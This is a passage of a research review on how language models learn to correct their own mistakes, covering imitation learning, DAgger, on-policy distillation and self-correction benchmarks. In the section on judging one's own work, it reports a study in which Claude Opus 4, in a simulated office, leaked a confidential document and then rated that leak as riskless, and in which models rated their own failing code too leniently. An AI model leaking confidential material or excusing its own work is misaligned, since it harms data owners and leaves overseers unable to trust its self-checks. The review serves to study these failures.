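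A Qwen model given neither kind of example started near zero but eventually caught up, reaching about 58%. It began to question and contradict itself more often, although it was rewarded only for correct answers and their format. By step 120, it was writing as two characters who called themselves "we". The reward seems to have brought out a pattern of dialogue that the model had already seen in pretraining, and examples of conversation gave the other models a head start. This supports the view that text supplies the parts of self-correction and later training connects them, but the evidence comes only from small models and mostly from one arithmetic game. The characters weren't a tutor and a pupil, so the experiment can't show that tutoring works better than any other exchange between two people.

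## Recorded demonstrations and correction of the learner's own attempts

Before large language models existed, robotics engineers already had two ways to teach a program to drive a car. They could train it to copy recordings of an expert driving, or let it drive and have the expert correct it. The mathematics of that choice also applies to text, because a model that predicts the next token of a transcript is copying whoever wrote it.

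### Copying an expert

Behaviour cloning trains a learner to choose the action that an expert chose in each recorded situation. Researchers call the situation a state, and the learner's rule for choosing actions a policy. When the expert is a driver, the state is the view of the road and the action is a turn of the wheel. Pretraining is behaviour cloning in which the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the experts are millions of writers, some of whom make mistakes, such as a nine-year-old who thinks that 7 × 8 is 54.

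Learning from recorded demonstrations is difficult because a learner's actions determine which states it meets next. A careful driver stays in the middle of the lane, so the recording contains few views from the verge. If a model trained to imitate the driver drifts towards the verge, it reaches states that the demonstrations never showed, where it is more likely to make another mistake and drift further. Similarly, a model trained only on flawless worked solutions has no examples of what a good writer does after a mistake such as writing 54.

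Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a limit on how bad this can get. Suppose that a task has *T* steps and that the clone has a chance ε of making a mistake in each state the expert visits. In the worst case, the clone gets every step wrong after its first mistake. The chance that the first mistake comes at step *t* is at most ε, and it spoils *T* − *t* + 1 steps, so the expected number of mistakes is at most

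ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2

With ε = 0.001 and *T* = 100, this is about 5 mistakes, compared with an average of 0.1 if one mistake never led to another. The general bound, ε*T*², is 10 because ε may be an average over steps with unequal risk. For example, a clone could have a 10% chance of going wrong at the first step and no chance at the other 99 as long as it stayed on the expert's route. Its average would still be 0.001, but one time in ten it would get all 100 steps wrong, for an average of 10 mistakes.

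Few real tasks are this unforgiving, but Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which the clone does almost as badly. Each slip makes every later output wrong until another slip cancels it. With the same ε and *T*, the clone makes about 4.7 mistakes.

### Asking the expert about the learner's mistakes

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

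1. An expert performs the task, and the learner trains on the recording.
2. The learner performs the task itself, while the program records every state it gets into.
3. The expert names the action they would have taken in each of those states.
4. The learner trains again on all the expert's answers so far, old and new.
5. The developer repeats steps 2 to 4 several times and keeps the version that does best in a test.

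In the simplest version, the learner stays in control throughout the attempt, so the car may leave the road even while the expert is indicating how to steer. The next version of the learner then trains on views from the roadside, each labelled with the expert's steering. Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game with a human expert and on Super Mario Bros. with a planning program as the expert, and it did better than earlier methods on both.

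Its guarantee is roughly *u*ε*T* plus a constant. The recoverability factor *u* is the most mistakes that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover in one step, *u* is 1, and the bound for ε = 0.001 and *T* = 100 is 0.1 mistakes plus the constant. If recovery takes five steps, the bound is 0.5 plus the constant. If even the expert cannot recover, *u* may be as large as 100, which brings the bound back to 10 plus the constant.

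Comparing 0.1 with 10 makes DAgger look somewhat better than it is. The constant doesn't grow with task length, but it could easily be larger than 0.1. In DAgger's bound, ε is also the error rate in the states that the learners reach, which are probably harder than those the expert reaches.

### When demonstrations are enough

Many researchers took the quadratic penalty as a reason to prefer live correction. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that it isn't inevitable. A clone avoids it if

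- it trains on the loss −log *p*, as language models do, and not on a count of mistakes;
- some setting of its parameters would reproduce the expert exactly;
- it uses the same parameters at every step;
- the expert always does the same thing in the same state.

Under these conditions, the chance that the clone departs from the expert anywhere in the task is at most a constant divided by the number of complete demonstrations, however long the task is. A departure may still spoil all *T* steps. If the chance of any departure is 0.001, the clone therefore makes at most 0.1 mistakes on average in a task of 100 steps and at most one in a task of 1,000, so the bound grows with *T* rather than *T*². The proof relies on the clone and the expert being in identical states until they first disagree. The chance of a disagreement is then the same whichever of them is acting, and it doesn't depend on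 what the clone does after leaving the expert's path. Foster and colleagues also prove that live correction can't improve on this bound in general.

Pretraining meets the conditions on loss and shared parameters. It fails the last condition, that the expert be predictable, because people don't always continue a sentence in the same way. With unpredictable experts the quadratic penalty can return, although live correction is subject to it too.

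It is harder to judge whether any setting of a model's parameters could reproduce its sources. In Foster and colleagues' experiments, longer tasks did not hurt the clone's performance when it controlled a walking figure or played an Atari game, but they did when it had to close a series of brackets in the right order, apparently because longer series require a more complex network. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) analyse models that can't reproduce their source. They measure a model's error as the distance between its distribution over whole texts and the true one, and show that next-token prediction can make this error larger than the best available model's by a factor that grows with the length of the text. Every method that adds up a loss over tokens has this problem, including methods that consult an expert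 live, so asking an expert more questions does not reliably fix the errors of a model that is too simple.

Even where all the conditions hold, Foster and colleagues prove only that the clone will do about as well as the expert. They don't assume that the expert is any good, so a perfect clone of careless pupils would also be careless.

They also describe cases in which acting and being corrected does help. In one two-step task, the expert's first action follows a very complicated pattern, but the right response to a wrong first action is simple. A clone has to learn the complicated pattern, which takes a huge number of demonstrations. A learner that gets live correction can make the first mistake and learn to repair it in only a few attempts. In a similar task, adding the expert's evaluation of every possible action to the recordings makes no difference, while a learner that acts for itself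 and receives the same evaluations succeeds quickly. These tasks are contrived, as Foster and colleagues admit, but they suggest that recovering from a mistake can be much easier to learn than avoiding it, and that a recording of someone who avoids it may not teach recovery at all.

### A teacher for every token

On-policy distillation applies DAgger's idea to language models. A small student model writes an answer, and a stronger teacher model computes how likely it would have been to write each token at the same point. The student then trains to bring its own probabilities closer to the teacher's. For a problem *x* and an answer *y*, the objective is

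loss = average over y written by the student of Σₙ D(student(· | x, y₁…yₙ₋₁), teacher(· | x, y₁…yₙ₋₁))

where *D* measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. Off-policy distillation uses the same formula, but the teacher writes *y*. *Off-policy* means that the learner trains on attempts someone else produced.

*On-Policy Distillation* was published by Thinking Machines, an AI company that offers tools for training models. It compares off-policy distillation to watching a grandmaster, who plays superbly in positions a novice will rarely reach. Reinforcement learning, which rewards whole attempts, is compared to playing without a coach and hearing only who won, and on-policy distillation to having someone grade each of your own moves. This last method goes back to *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023) and is now common. According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in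 2026 (so far)* (2026), NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra learned from more than ten specialized teachers this way.

The choice of *D* strongly affects self-correction. Developers usually choose the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities. Forward KL weights this average by the teacher's probabilities, and reverse KL weights it by the student's. Suppose a student has just written "7 × 8 = 54", the teacher would write "Wait" next with probability 0.3 and the student with probability 0.001, and all other continuations count as a single token. Forward KL pushes up the student's score for "Wait" with a force of 0.3 − 0.001 = 0.299. The force from reverse KL is only about 0.006, because it includes the student's probability as a factor.

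Reverse KL, the usual choice for on-policy distillation, is good at suppressing things the student should not write but poor at teaching it a correction it almost never attempts, because the feedback can only strengthen a move that the student sometimes makes. Thinking Machines therefore starts from students that have already trained on many of a teacher's recorded solutions. Here, text seems to supply the parts of self-correction, and later training seems to connect them.

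### Does it matter who made the attempt?

Some of the reported gains are large. Thinking Machines quotes results from the Qwen3 developers, who started with a student model that scored 55.0% on competition maths problems after off-policy distillation. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% and took 17,920 hours of processor time, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800 hours. But such comparisons change several things at once. In on-policy distillation the teacher model scores every token, while reinforcement learning gives one reward for the whole answer, so the advantage may come from the amount of feedback.

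Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, trained a student with 1 billion parameters from a teacher with 8 billion on medical questions, science questions and the arithmetic game Countdown. They separately varied who wrote the attempts, which form of KL they used and how large a change the student made at each step, keeping everything else the same. The best average accuracy was 72% when the student wrote the attempts and 73% when the teacher did. With forward KL, accuracy stayed between 71% and 73% in every condition, but with reverse KL it ranged from 35% to 72%.

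Students trained on their own attempts did score 10 to 15 points higher on a harder version of Countdown, which used four numbers where the training problems had three. But this lead didn't reliably last through further training with rewards, and the best final results came from students that had learned from the teacher's attempts, even though some of these started near zero. On maths problems with longer solutions, the on-policy student with reverse KL did best, though Piskorz and colleagues ran each condition only once. The theory of compounding error would predict an advantage there, since small differences have more steps in which to grow.

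None of these tests counted corrections, so a student could do well by making fewer mistakes. More suggestive evidence comes from a side experiment in which nearly all the students began to answer in Spanish when the teacher reasoned in Spanish. The exceptions were students that trained on their own attempts with reverse KL. A student that copies recorded attempts may likewise pick up a teacher's habit of writing "Wait" as a feature of style.

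Feedback on a student's own attempts can also be bad. *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (Di, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in which teachers became less useful as the student's text grew longer, scored wrong answers above right ones, or encouraged meaningless repetition. Like the clone, a teacher may face text unlike anything it was trained on, such as a student's confused, partial solution.

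Their own analysis shows how forward and reverse KL combine several teachers. For example, one teacher might give 56 a probability of 0.9 and 54 a probability of 0.1, while a misguided one gives 56 only 0.001 and 54 the rest. With forward KL, the student learns the ordinary average, which gives 56 about 0.45. With reverse KL, it learns a geometric average, in which one very low probability can nearly rule out an answer, and 56 gets only about 0.09. If the second teacher is instead ignorant and gives each answer 0.5, reverse KL gives 56 a probability of 0.75, slightly better than the 0.70 from forward KL.

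### Why recorded corrections failed in 2024

In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked whether recordings could teach self-correction itself. They had Gemini 1.5 Flash solve maths problems, told it that its solution might contain an error, and had it try again. They then trained copies of the model on recordings of such attempts. One method kept only the recordings in which a wrong answer became right, while another paired the model's wrong solutions with correct ones. Each had a variant that added examples in which both attempts were right.

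| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Wrong made right | Right made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| The same, plus answers right both times | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Wrong solutions paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| The same, plus answers right both times | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |

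The untrained model corrected about a tenth of its wrong answers and changed nearly a third of its right answers to wrong ones. Training on successful corrections increased that second share, probably because every example showed a first answer that needed changing. The other methods mainly taught the model to keep its first answers. In the last row, it no longer changed any answer from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

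Kumar and colleagues identify two causes. One is a known problem with models trained to imitate recorded examples, which is that they meet situations the examples didn't cover. During training, the model that learned from paired solutions got better at correcting a fixed set of the original model's first attempts, including attempts at problems it had not trained on, but much worse at correcting its own new attempts. The recorded mistakes came from an earlier version of the same model, so they should have resembled its current mistakes far more closely than a schoolchild's mistakes would.

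The other cause, which they call behaviour collapse, also affects simple reinforcement learning. A model rewarded for correct answers can do well by giving its best answer first and changing little or nothing afterwards. Their method, SCoRe, therefore first rewards correct second attempts while keeping the first attempts close to those of the original model, so that the model has real mistakes to work on. It then rewards both attempts, with a bonus for progress from the first to the second. After this training, accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points between attempts, compared with a fall of 11.2 points for the original model.

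This is good evidence that practice on one's own mistakes adds something that recordings of mistakes did not, but weaker evidence about internalized regulation, because the model still received a written cue before every second attempt. The models are also old, and fine-tuning on recorded corrections has worked better in some other experiments. The recordings may also have been poor teaching material, because they followed a wrong solution with an unrelated right one, without showing where the mistake was as the tutor in the 7 × 8 lesson does.

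### Feedback is not yet scaffolding

On-policy feedback is contingent in that it depends on what the learner has just written, but it is otherwise an unusual kind of tutoring.

Correcting a learner's own attempts usually doesn't involve diagnosing the error. In an example from Thinking Machines, a student model answered a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan by doing the arithmetic without accounting for the ice melting. The teacher model, which could solve the problem, gave low probabilities to the tokens that began the wrong line of reasoning, but it did not penalize the final wrong answer, because that answer was predictable from the preceding text. A human tutor would ask what happens to ice in a hot pan, whereas the student model is pushed away from certain tokens at certain points and has to learn from many examples what they have in common.

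The help also doesn't vary by degree, as it would under the contingency rule. In on-policy distillation, the teacher supplies its full preferences at every token, which is closest to constant demonstration, while a reward for the final answer supplies no help. The student also writes without access to the teacher's preferences, and the correction reaches it only as a change to its parameters.

Fading has a closer counterpart in DAgger. The developer can let the expert control part of each attempt and reduce that share every round, for example from all of the steps to half, then a quarter. This schedule is set in advance, so it doesn't depend on whether the learner has improved. Ross and colleagues found that giving the learner complete control after the first round often worked best.

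The match between teacher and student seems to matter. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that on-policy distillation works only if the teacher and student have compatible ways of thinking and the teacher can do something the student has not already met in training. A higher score alone does not make a model a good teacher. Vygotsky held a similar view of how children learn by imitation.

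### A teacher for a very small model

Salhan, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Teacher Demonstrations in a BabyLM's Zone of Proximal Development*, tried to build this kind of interaction deliberately. Their student was a 125-million-parameter model trained on 100 million words, chosen to be plausible input for a developing child. It could write grammatical sentences but was very poor at conversation. For example, when asked what it liked to do in summer, it replied, "What's the matter?" and continued in an angry tone.

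In ContingentChat, the student model reads two turns of a recorded telephone conversation and writes the next one. A much larger teacher model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then writes a better version of that turn, and the student trains to prefer the teacher's version to its own. This repeats for five rounds with new conversations. The student's score rose from 70.5% to 75.7% on a grammar test and from 55.2% to 67.7% on a supplementary test. Its replies also became more cohesive. But people who judged ten longer dialogues found most of them grammatical and cohesive, and none appropriate, coherent or concise.

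In a second experiment, a different teacher model's vocabulary was matched to the student's supposed level, moving through successive levels of a scale for language learners from easiest to hardest. Another student got the levels in reverse order. After five rounds, the two students averaged 30.727 and 30.728 across all the tests, slightly below the 30.899 of the best student in the first experiment.

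This does not show that contingency is useless to a model. The levels followed a timetable, so the teacher's vocabulary would have been the same however well or badly the student was doing, and Wood would not call that contingent. Salhan and colleagues suggest that the second student lacked continuing feedback on its own replies, but they describe it training on the same kind of comparison between its replies and the teacher's. They also had no student that only read the teacher's replies, so they cannot tell whether rewriting a student's own turns helps it more.

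A rewrite can be tailored to a student's attempt without correcting it. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Compression with Mixed-Policy Distillation*, had a teacher shorten a student's reasoning and then trained the student on the short version. The student used up to 27.1% fewer tokens and generally became a little more accurate. But the teacher was told to summarize the reasoning and add nothing new, so a faithful summary would have kept any mistakes. Because the training was aimed at brevity, its success is little evidence about repairing mistakes.

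### When is a collection of lessons broad enough?

DAgger trains a learner on states it reached itself, each paired with what an expert would do there. Tutoring transcripts look similar, except that other learners reached the states. If those learners made the same mistakes the model makes, it might not matter that the model itself was never tutored.

The condition is easy to write down. Let *C* be the largest ratio between how often the learner meets a state and how often that state appears in the collection. Then

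error rate in the learner's states ≤ C × error rate in the collection's states

Suppose a certain slip makes up 2% of the states a model gets into but only 0.1% of those in the lessons, and no other state is more under-represented. *C* is then 20. A model that responds wrongly in 0.1% of the lessons' states could respond wrongly in up to 2% of its own. Over 100 steps, with each mistake setting it back one step, it would make up to 2 mistakes instead of 0.1. If a state never appears in the lessons, *C* is infinite and the formula gives no bound.

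Coverage is probably excellent for single multiplications, since children have written down almost every wrong product, but it is much harder to achieve for longer work. If each of ten steps can be right or go wrong in three ways, there are 4¹⁰ (about a million) possible solutions, and no collection will contain them all. The model then has to treat new mistakes like old ones of the same kind. Models often do this well, so requiring exact matches is too strict. But the experiment by Kumar and colleagues shows that such generalization can fail even between two versions of one model.

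Ai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory Learnability for Offline On-Policy Distillation with Imperfect Teachers*, provide evidence that, by contrast, feedback doesn't have to be live, at least in maths. They studied a form of on-policy distillation that records a student's attempts and the teacher's probabilities for them once, before training, and then reuses them. A student with 4 billion parameters scored 66.4% on competition maths problems after training on these recordings, compared with 65.4% after live on-policy distillation. Their own version, which gives some recorded attempts more weight than others, reached 69.1%. Results on programming problems were mixed, and the live method worked better on them for a smaller student. It seems to be enough that the attempts came from an early version of the student and that the teacher gave probabilities for every token. The tests also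 measured whether the student solved problems, not whether it corrected its mistakes, which may be why recordings did so much better here than in Kumar and colleagues' experiment.

Tutoring transcripts start at a disadvantage because they contain other people's attempts rather than the model's own. They also usually show the tutor making the correction, which leaves a gap that more transcripts of the same kind won't fill. Because a state includes whose turn it is, a collection can contain thousands of corrections after a pupil's turn ends but hardly any in the middle of an answer, where the model needs them.

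For self-correction, a collection therefore has to include mistakes the learner is likely to make, followed by the same writer noticing and repairing them. First-person solutions with their false starts left in would qualify, as would tutoring transcripts that a developer has rewritten as one person's working. Even these will go out of date, because as the model stops making the mistakes they cover well, a growing share of its remaining mistakes will be ones they cover badly. This is why DAgger collects new mistakes from the learner in every round.

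## Correcting others' errors and correcting one's own

Researchers first tried to get language models to correct themselves by asking a model a question, then asking it to look for problems in its answer and answer again. Some early papers reported large gains, but Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that two of the best-known methods relied on an answer key. These methods let the model try again only when its answer was wrong, so it could never change a right answer to a wrong one.

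An answer key that shows which questions to retry helps a model a lot, even if the model learns nothing from reviewing its answers. On CommonSenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge with five options per question, GPT-3.5 scored 75.8% at first and 89.7% after up to two more tries at the questions it had got wrong. Guessing at random among the options it had not yet tried would have raised its score to about 88%.

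Without the key, all four models scored lower after two rounds of review than before. The table gives some of the results.

| Model and test | First answer | After one review | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, word problems (GSM8K) | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, word problems | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| Llama 2, word problems | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |

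The wording of the request mattered. Llama 2's accuracy fell from 62.0% to 43.5% after one review of its answers when the prompt asked it to report any serious problems, but only to 58.0% when the prompt asked it to verify its answer. Asking a model to look for problems seems to act partly as a hint that there are some.

*Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) replied that models can correct themselves if the prompt is neutral and the temperature is zero (so the model always picks its most probable next token). But Huang and colleagues had already used a temperature of zero for Llama 2 and GPT-4 Turbo, and both did worse after trying to correct themselves.

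### Finding a mistake and fixing it

In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested finding errors and correcting them separately. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions by Google's PaLM 2 to five kinds of problem, such as sorting words alphabetically or keeping track of objects that people swap. For four of the five, human annotators with no special expertise marked the first wrong step and agreed almost perfectly. GPT-4, the best of the five models tested, found the first mistake, or correctly reported that there was none, only 52.9% of the time.

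A program tested whether PaLM 2 could correct its mistakes by returning it to its first wrong step, having it write a different step, and letting it finish from there. This corrected 44% of the wrong answers about swapped objects and 24% of those about word order, compared with 20% and 12% when the program returned it to a random step. PaLM 2 could therefore often do better once something else had found the mistake, though it never had to understand what the mistake was.

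In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reviewed the research up to May 2024 and also concluded that feedback was the bottleneck. They found no convincing case of a model correcting itself through prompting alone, except on tasks unusually well suited to self-correction. Self-correction worked when the feedback came from a reliable source outside the model, such as a program that runs the code, or when developers had fine-tuned the model on a large set of corrections.

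These results can be explained without assuming that models have special difficulty with their own mistakes. GPT-4 was looking for PaLM 2's errors, and *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models also struggled to locate the first error in a student's solution, even when given a correct solution. A model that can't find a student's mistake is unlikely to find its own. To test whether it matters whose mistake it is, researchers needed mistakes that a model could correct in someone else's work.

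### The same mistake in two places

A chat model reads a conversation as one text, with labels marking the user's turns and the model's own. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025; later revised) uses these labels to present the same mistake in two places. An external error is in the user's turn, and the model replies to it. An internal error is in the model's own turn, as if the model had just written it, and the model continues from there.

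In one example, the question is 1 + 1. When the words "The answer is 3" appeared in the model's own turn, the model ended the turn without correcting the error. When the same words appeared in the user's turn, it replied that the answer was 2 and suggested checking with counting blocks.

Tsui tested 14 openly available models, none of them in a reasoning mode, on three sets of errors:

- 286 trivial questions, such as which letter comes after A, each with an obviously wrong answer;
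- 1,313 word problems from GSM8K, with a mistake that GPT-4.1 had inserted into the solution;
- 448 harder maths problems, with solutions in which a language model had really gone wrong.

Accuracy is the share of problems on which the model still arrives at the right final answer. The self-correction blind spot is the share of a model's success with external errors that it loses when the same errors are internal:

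blind spot = 1 − (accuracy on internal errors / accuracy on external errors)

For instance, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, got 65.2% of the word problems right when the error was external and 1.9% when it was internal. Its blind spot was 1 − 0.019/0.652 = 0.971, a relative drop in accuracy of about 97%. A model that does equally well in both cases has a blind spot of zero.

The average blind spot was 64.5%. It varied widely, even on the trivial questions, where Llama 4 Scout recovered from 97.6% of internal errors and two Qwen3 models from 0.4%. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) likewise reports that models without reasoning training can recover from errors that researchers insert into their working, so the failure isn't universal. It also isn't limited to open models, since Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, from 2025, had an average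 blind spot of 41.4%.

The same pattern appeared on two of Tyen and colleagues' problem types. Qwen3-14B got 99.6% of the swapped-object problems right when PaLM 2's faulty solution was in the user's turn and 9.6% when it was in the model's own. This doesn't contradict the finding that models are bad at locating mistakes, because a model replying to a user can ignore the faulty solution and solve the problem from scratch without looking for the error.

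The comparison therefore changes more than the apparent author. The model responds to an external error in a new turn, where it has to write something, but it continues from an internal error at the end of what looks like a finished answer, where it would usually stop. Tsui acknowledges that role and turn position vary together in this design, and so makes claims only about conversational role, not authorship.

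The external condition puts the model in the position of a tutor in a transcript, who speaks after the pupil has finished, and the internal condition puts it in the position of the pupil. Since tutors in transcripts correct pupils far more often than pupils correct themselves, a model that had learned from such text would correct more errors in the external condition than in the internal one. But Tsui tested only post-trained models, and attributes the gap to post-training.

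### One word and 5,306 examples

Tsui's evidence for blaming post-training starts with a count of correction markers such as "Wait", "But", "However" and "No". In five common collections of training examples for ordinary assistants, the median example contains none. In two collections written by reasoning models, the medians are 30 and 170. Reasoning models' much longer answers inflate these counts, but a median of zero is still striking because "But" is such a common word.

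If models fail to correct themselves because they rarely write such markers, supplying one might be enough. Tsui added the word "Wait" after each internal error and let the models continue. The table gives the average accuracy of the 14 models.

| Set of errors | External | Internal | Internal, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| Word problems | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
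| Harder maths | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

This one word reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. A single word can't teach a model arithmetic, so the models must already have been able to reach these answers.

The result is much weaker evidence of self-regulation. The experimenter wrote the "Wait" and placed it exactly where there was a mistake, so the model did not start the check. Huang and colleagues' models lost accuracy by changing correct answers to wrong ones, but this test contains no correct answers, so even a model that treated every answer as wrong could do well on it.

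Tsui then tried to train the habit into Llama 3.1 8B. The training data were 5,306 short traces from a collection of reasoning models' working, and the model went through them twice. The blind spot fell by 76.0% on average. On the word problems, the new accuracies were 55.6% for external errors and 36.3% for internal ones:

blind spot = 1 − 0.363/0.556 = 0.347

This is far below the earlier 0.971, but a small part of the drop comes from the model getting worse at external errors. If it had stayed at 65.2% on those, the blind spot would be 0.443. The model still improved on internal errors, from 1.9% to 36.3%. More than 98% of the traces were not about maths, so it seems to have picked up a general habit of reconsidering rather than new mathematical knowledge.

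A model can also have a small blind spot and still be poor at correcting errors. After this training, Llama's blind spot on the harder maths was only 0.212, but it failed to recover from about 77% of the internal errors. By Tsui's definition, even a model that never corrects an external error has a blind spot of zero.

### Inside the model

Because the two conditions differ only in the labels, Tsui could also compare a model's internal activity between them. Tsui recorded the activity at the last token of the error, averaged it over many problems in each condition, and subtracted one average from the other. The result is a steering direction, a pattern that can be added to or removed from the model's activity, as in the Countdown experiment. Tsui calls it the conversational-role direction.

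Removing the pattern while Llama 3.1 8B processed internal errors raised its accuracy on the word problems from 1.9% to 25.8%. Adding the pattern lowered accuracy to zero, and a random pattern of the same size left it at 1.9%. The pattern also worked on the other two sets of errors, though Tsui had computed it from the word problems alone. The effects were smaller in Qwen2.5 7B at the same strength, and on the trivial questions they were too small to distinguish from chance.

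When Tsui increased the strength, Llama sometimes wrote the label that opens an assistant's turn before correcting the error, as if its own words had come from a user. Its accuracy on the trivial questions fell back from 48.6% to 27.3% at this strength.

"Wait" barely changes the activity along this direction, so it must work some other way. Tsui suspects that the model learned an association in pretraining, where such words often come before a second look. At least two methods can therefore trigger the same corrections, which makes it harder to attribute the failure to any one missing ability. The evidence for the direction comes from two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and larger models may work differently.

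### Reasoning models

The blind spot nearly disappears in reasoning models and is sometimes slightly negative, meaning that a model does better with internal errors than with external ones. The clearest comparison involves the Qwen3 models, whose thinking mode users can switch on or off. Averaged over the three sets, Qwen3-32B reached the right answer after 4.5% of internal errors with thinking off, 79.3% with thinking off but "Wait" added, and 89.4% with thinking on.

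The model uses the same weights in both modes, so it has the ability to recover even when it doesn't use it. This fits the idea that training must connect skills a model already has, but the connection can be quite narrow. Qwen's developers had trained the model to reason at length, yet it still left errors uncorrected when the conversation began in the other mode.

### Mistakes the models really made

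All these errors came from outside the model. Tsui wanted to isolate mistakes the model could correct, and a model's own mistakes may reflect ignorance. The 64.5% figure is therefore not an estimate of how often models overlook their own mistakes in ordinary use.

Tsui therefore also collected maths and factual mistakes that three small models had made and left uncorrected, and showed each model its own mistakes as if a user had written them. The formula is useless here because Tsui selected only uncorrected mistakes, so accuracy on the internal errors is always zero. When the mistakes appeared as a user's, the models corrected between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, corrected about 27 of 274 maths solutions.

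This is a modest lower bound on how many of their mistakes the models could have caught. Some of the successes may be second attempts that happened to go better. The models probably lacked the knowledge to correct most of the remaining 89% or more, since they were small and many of the problems were at olympiad level. Without the two hardest sources, the share of maths mistakes that the models corrected rose to between 10.5% and 12.5%.

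The blind spot exists, but for these models it explains far fewer real failures than readers might infer from the headline figure. A child who believes that 7 × 8 is 54 needs a lesson in multiplication, and better checking habits will not help much until they have had one.

### Judging one's own finished work

Developers often ask a model whether code it has just written is correct, or ask an agent whether an action it took was safe. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate such code and actions on a numerical scale, and varied whether the work appeared in a user's turn in a new conversation or in the model's own turn.

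In one test, the models wrote patches for real software faults, and the project's own tests determined whether each patch worked. When a model rated its patches in a new conversation, it rated a randomly chosen working patch above a randomly chosen failing one 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when it rated the patch in a later turn of a conversation that showed the patch as its own, and to 89% when it wrote and rated the patch in a single turn. Most of the drop came from higher ratings for patches that failed.

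In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document as 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but as 0 when it had just leaked the document itself. Shifts in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common.

The experiment also separates two things that Tsui's could not. Telling a model that it had written a piece of code usually changed its rating by less than half a point out of ten. Placing the code in the model's own turn had a larger effect, which in the coding tests was strongest when the model had actually written the code. When a model rated another model's patches, it distinguished good from bad 99% of the time, wherever they appeared. A developer who tests a self-checking model on a fixed collection of other models' mistakes could therefore miss the problem entirely.

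Khullar and colleagues asked their models for a judgement, whereas Tsui's models had to start the check themselves. This difference may explain the apparent conflict with Tsui's results, where placing someone else's error in the model's turn was enough to produce a large gap. Together, the two experiments suggest that starting to check is the larger difficulty. When asked, models judge their own code somewhat too leniently but still tell most good patches from bad ones.

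Khullar and colleagues tested longer reasoning on one model, Claude Sonnet 4, and found that it did not reliably reduce the bias. Reasoning models may have learned to catch mistakes as they work without learning to judge finished work impartially. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, and later ones may differ.

A model told that its answer is wrong may still not identify the cause. Zhou (2026), in *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing*, had Qwen3-8B answer questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs. After each wrong answer, a program forced the model to classify its error as one of five types, such as a faulty inference or a search in the wrong paragraph, and to write a rule for the next attempt. In the first round, the model attributed the error to the answer's formatting in 96 of 100 diagnoses. Accuracy was 38%, compared with 50% when the model reflected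 in its own words.

The drop is only marginally significant, and Zhou chose 55 of the questions because the free reflections had previously led to a right answer on them, which favours the older method. The diagnoses are more informative. All of them were perfect in form, but few identified anything beyond surface errors. The model can clearly fill in a report about its own errors without finding them.

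### Learning from judging others

Practice at judging others' work might still help a model with its own. In *Critique Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Yue and Chen (2025) collected 50,000 questions, mostly in maths, and answers of mixed quality. GPT-4o critiqued each answer as if a student had written it and judged whether it was right. The researchers then trained smaller models to generate these critiques from the questions and answers.

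This is close to training on tutoring transcripts, except that the loss is computed only on the tutor's words, not on the pupil's mistake. The table shows the average score of one 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-Math, on six sets of maths problems.

| What the model learned to write | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing (no further training) | 37.8% |
| The original answers | 35.1% |
| Original answers that GPT-4o judged correct | 40.4% |
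| GPT-4o's own answers | 50.4% |
| GPT-4o's criticism of the original answers | 57.1% |

Criticism worked better than good answers from the same teacher, and this held for two other base models. Short criticisms still led to 55.2%, so length wasn't the main reason. The criticisms didn't have to be flawless, since about a fifth of a sample of 50 contained errors. It also didn't matter much whose answers GPT-4o criticized, as the score was 55.1% when they were Qwen2.5-Math's own.

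*Critique-Guided Distillation for Robust Reasoning via Refinement* (2025) adds that the criticism has to fit the answer. In a small version of that experiment, specific criticisms raised scores on a set of competition problems by 5 points compared with a generic placeholder, while irrelevant criticisms led to lower scores than the placeholder. The tutor is responding to somebody else's attempt, but a model that reads both can apparently learn from how the reply fits the attempt.

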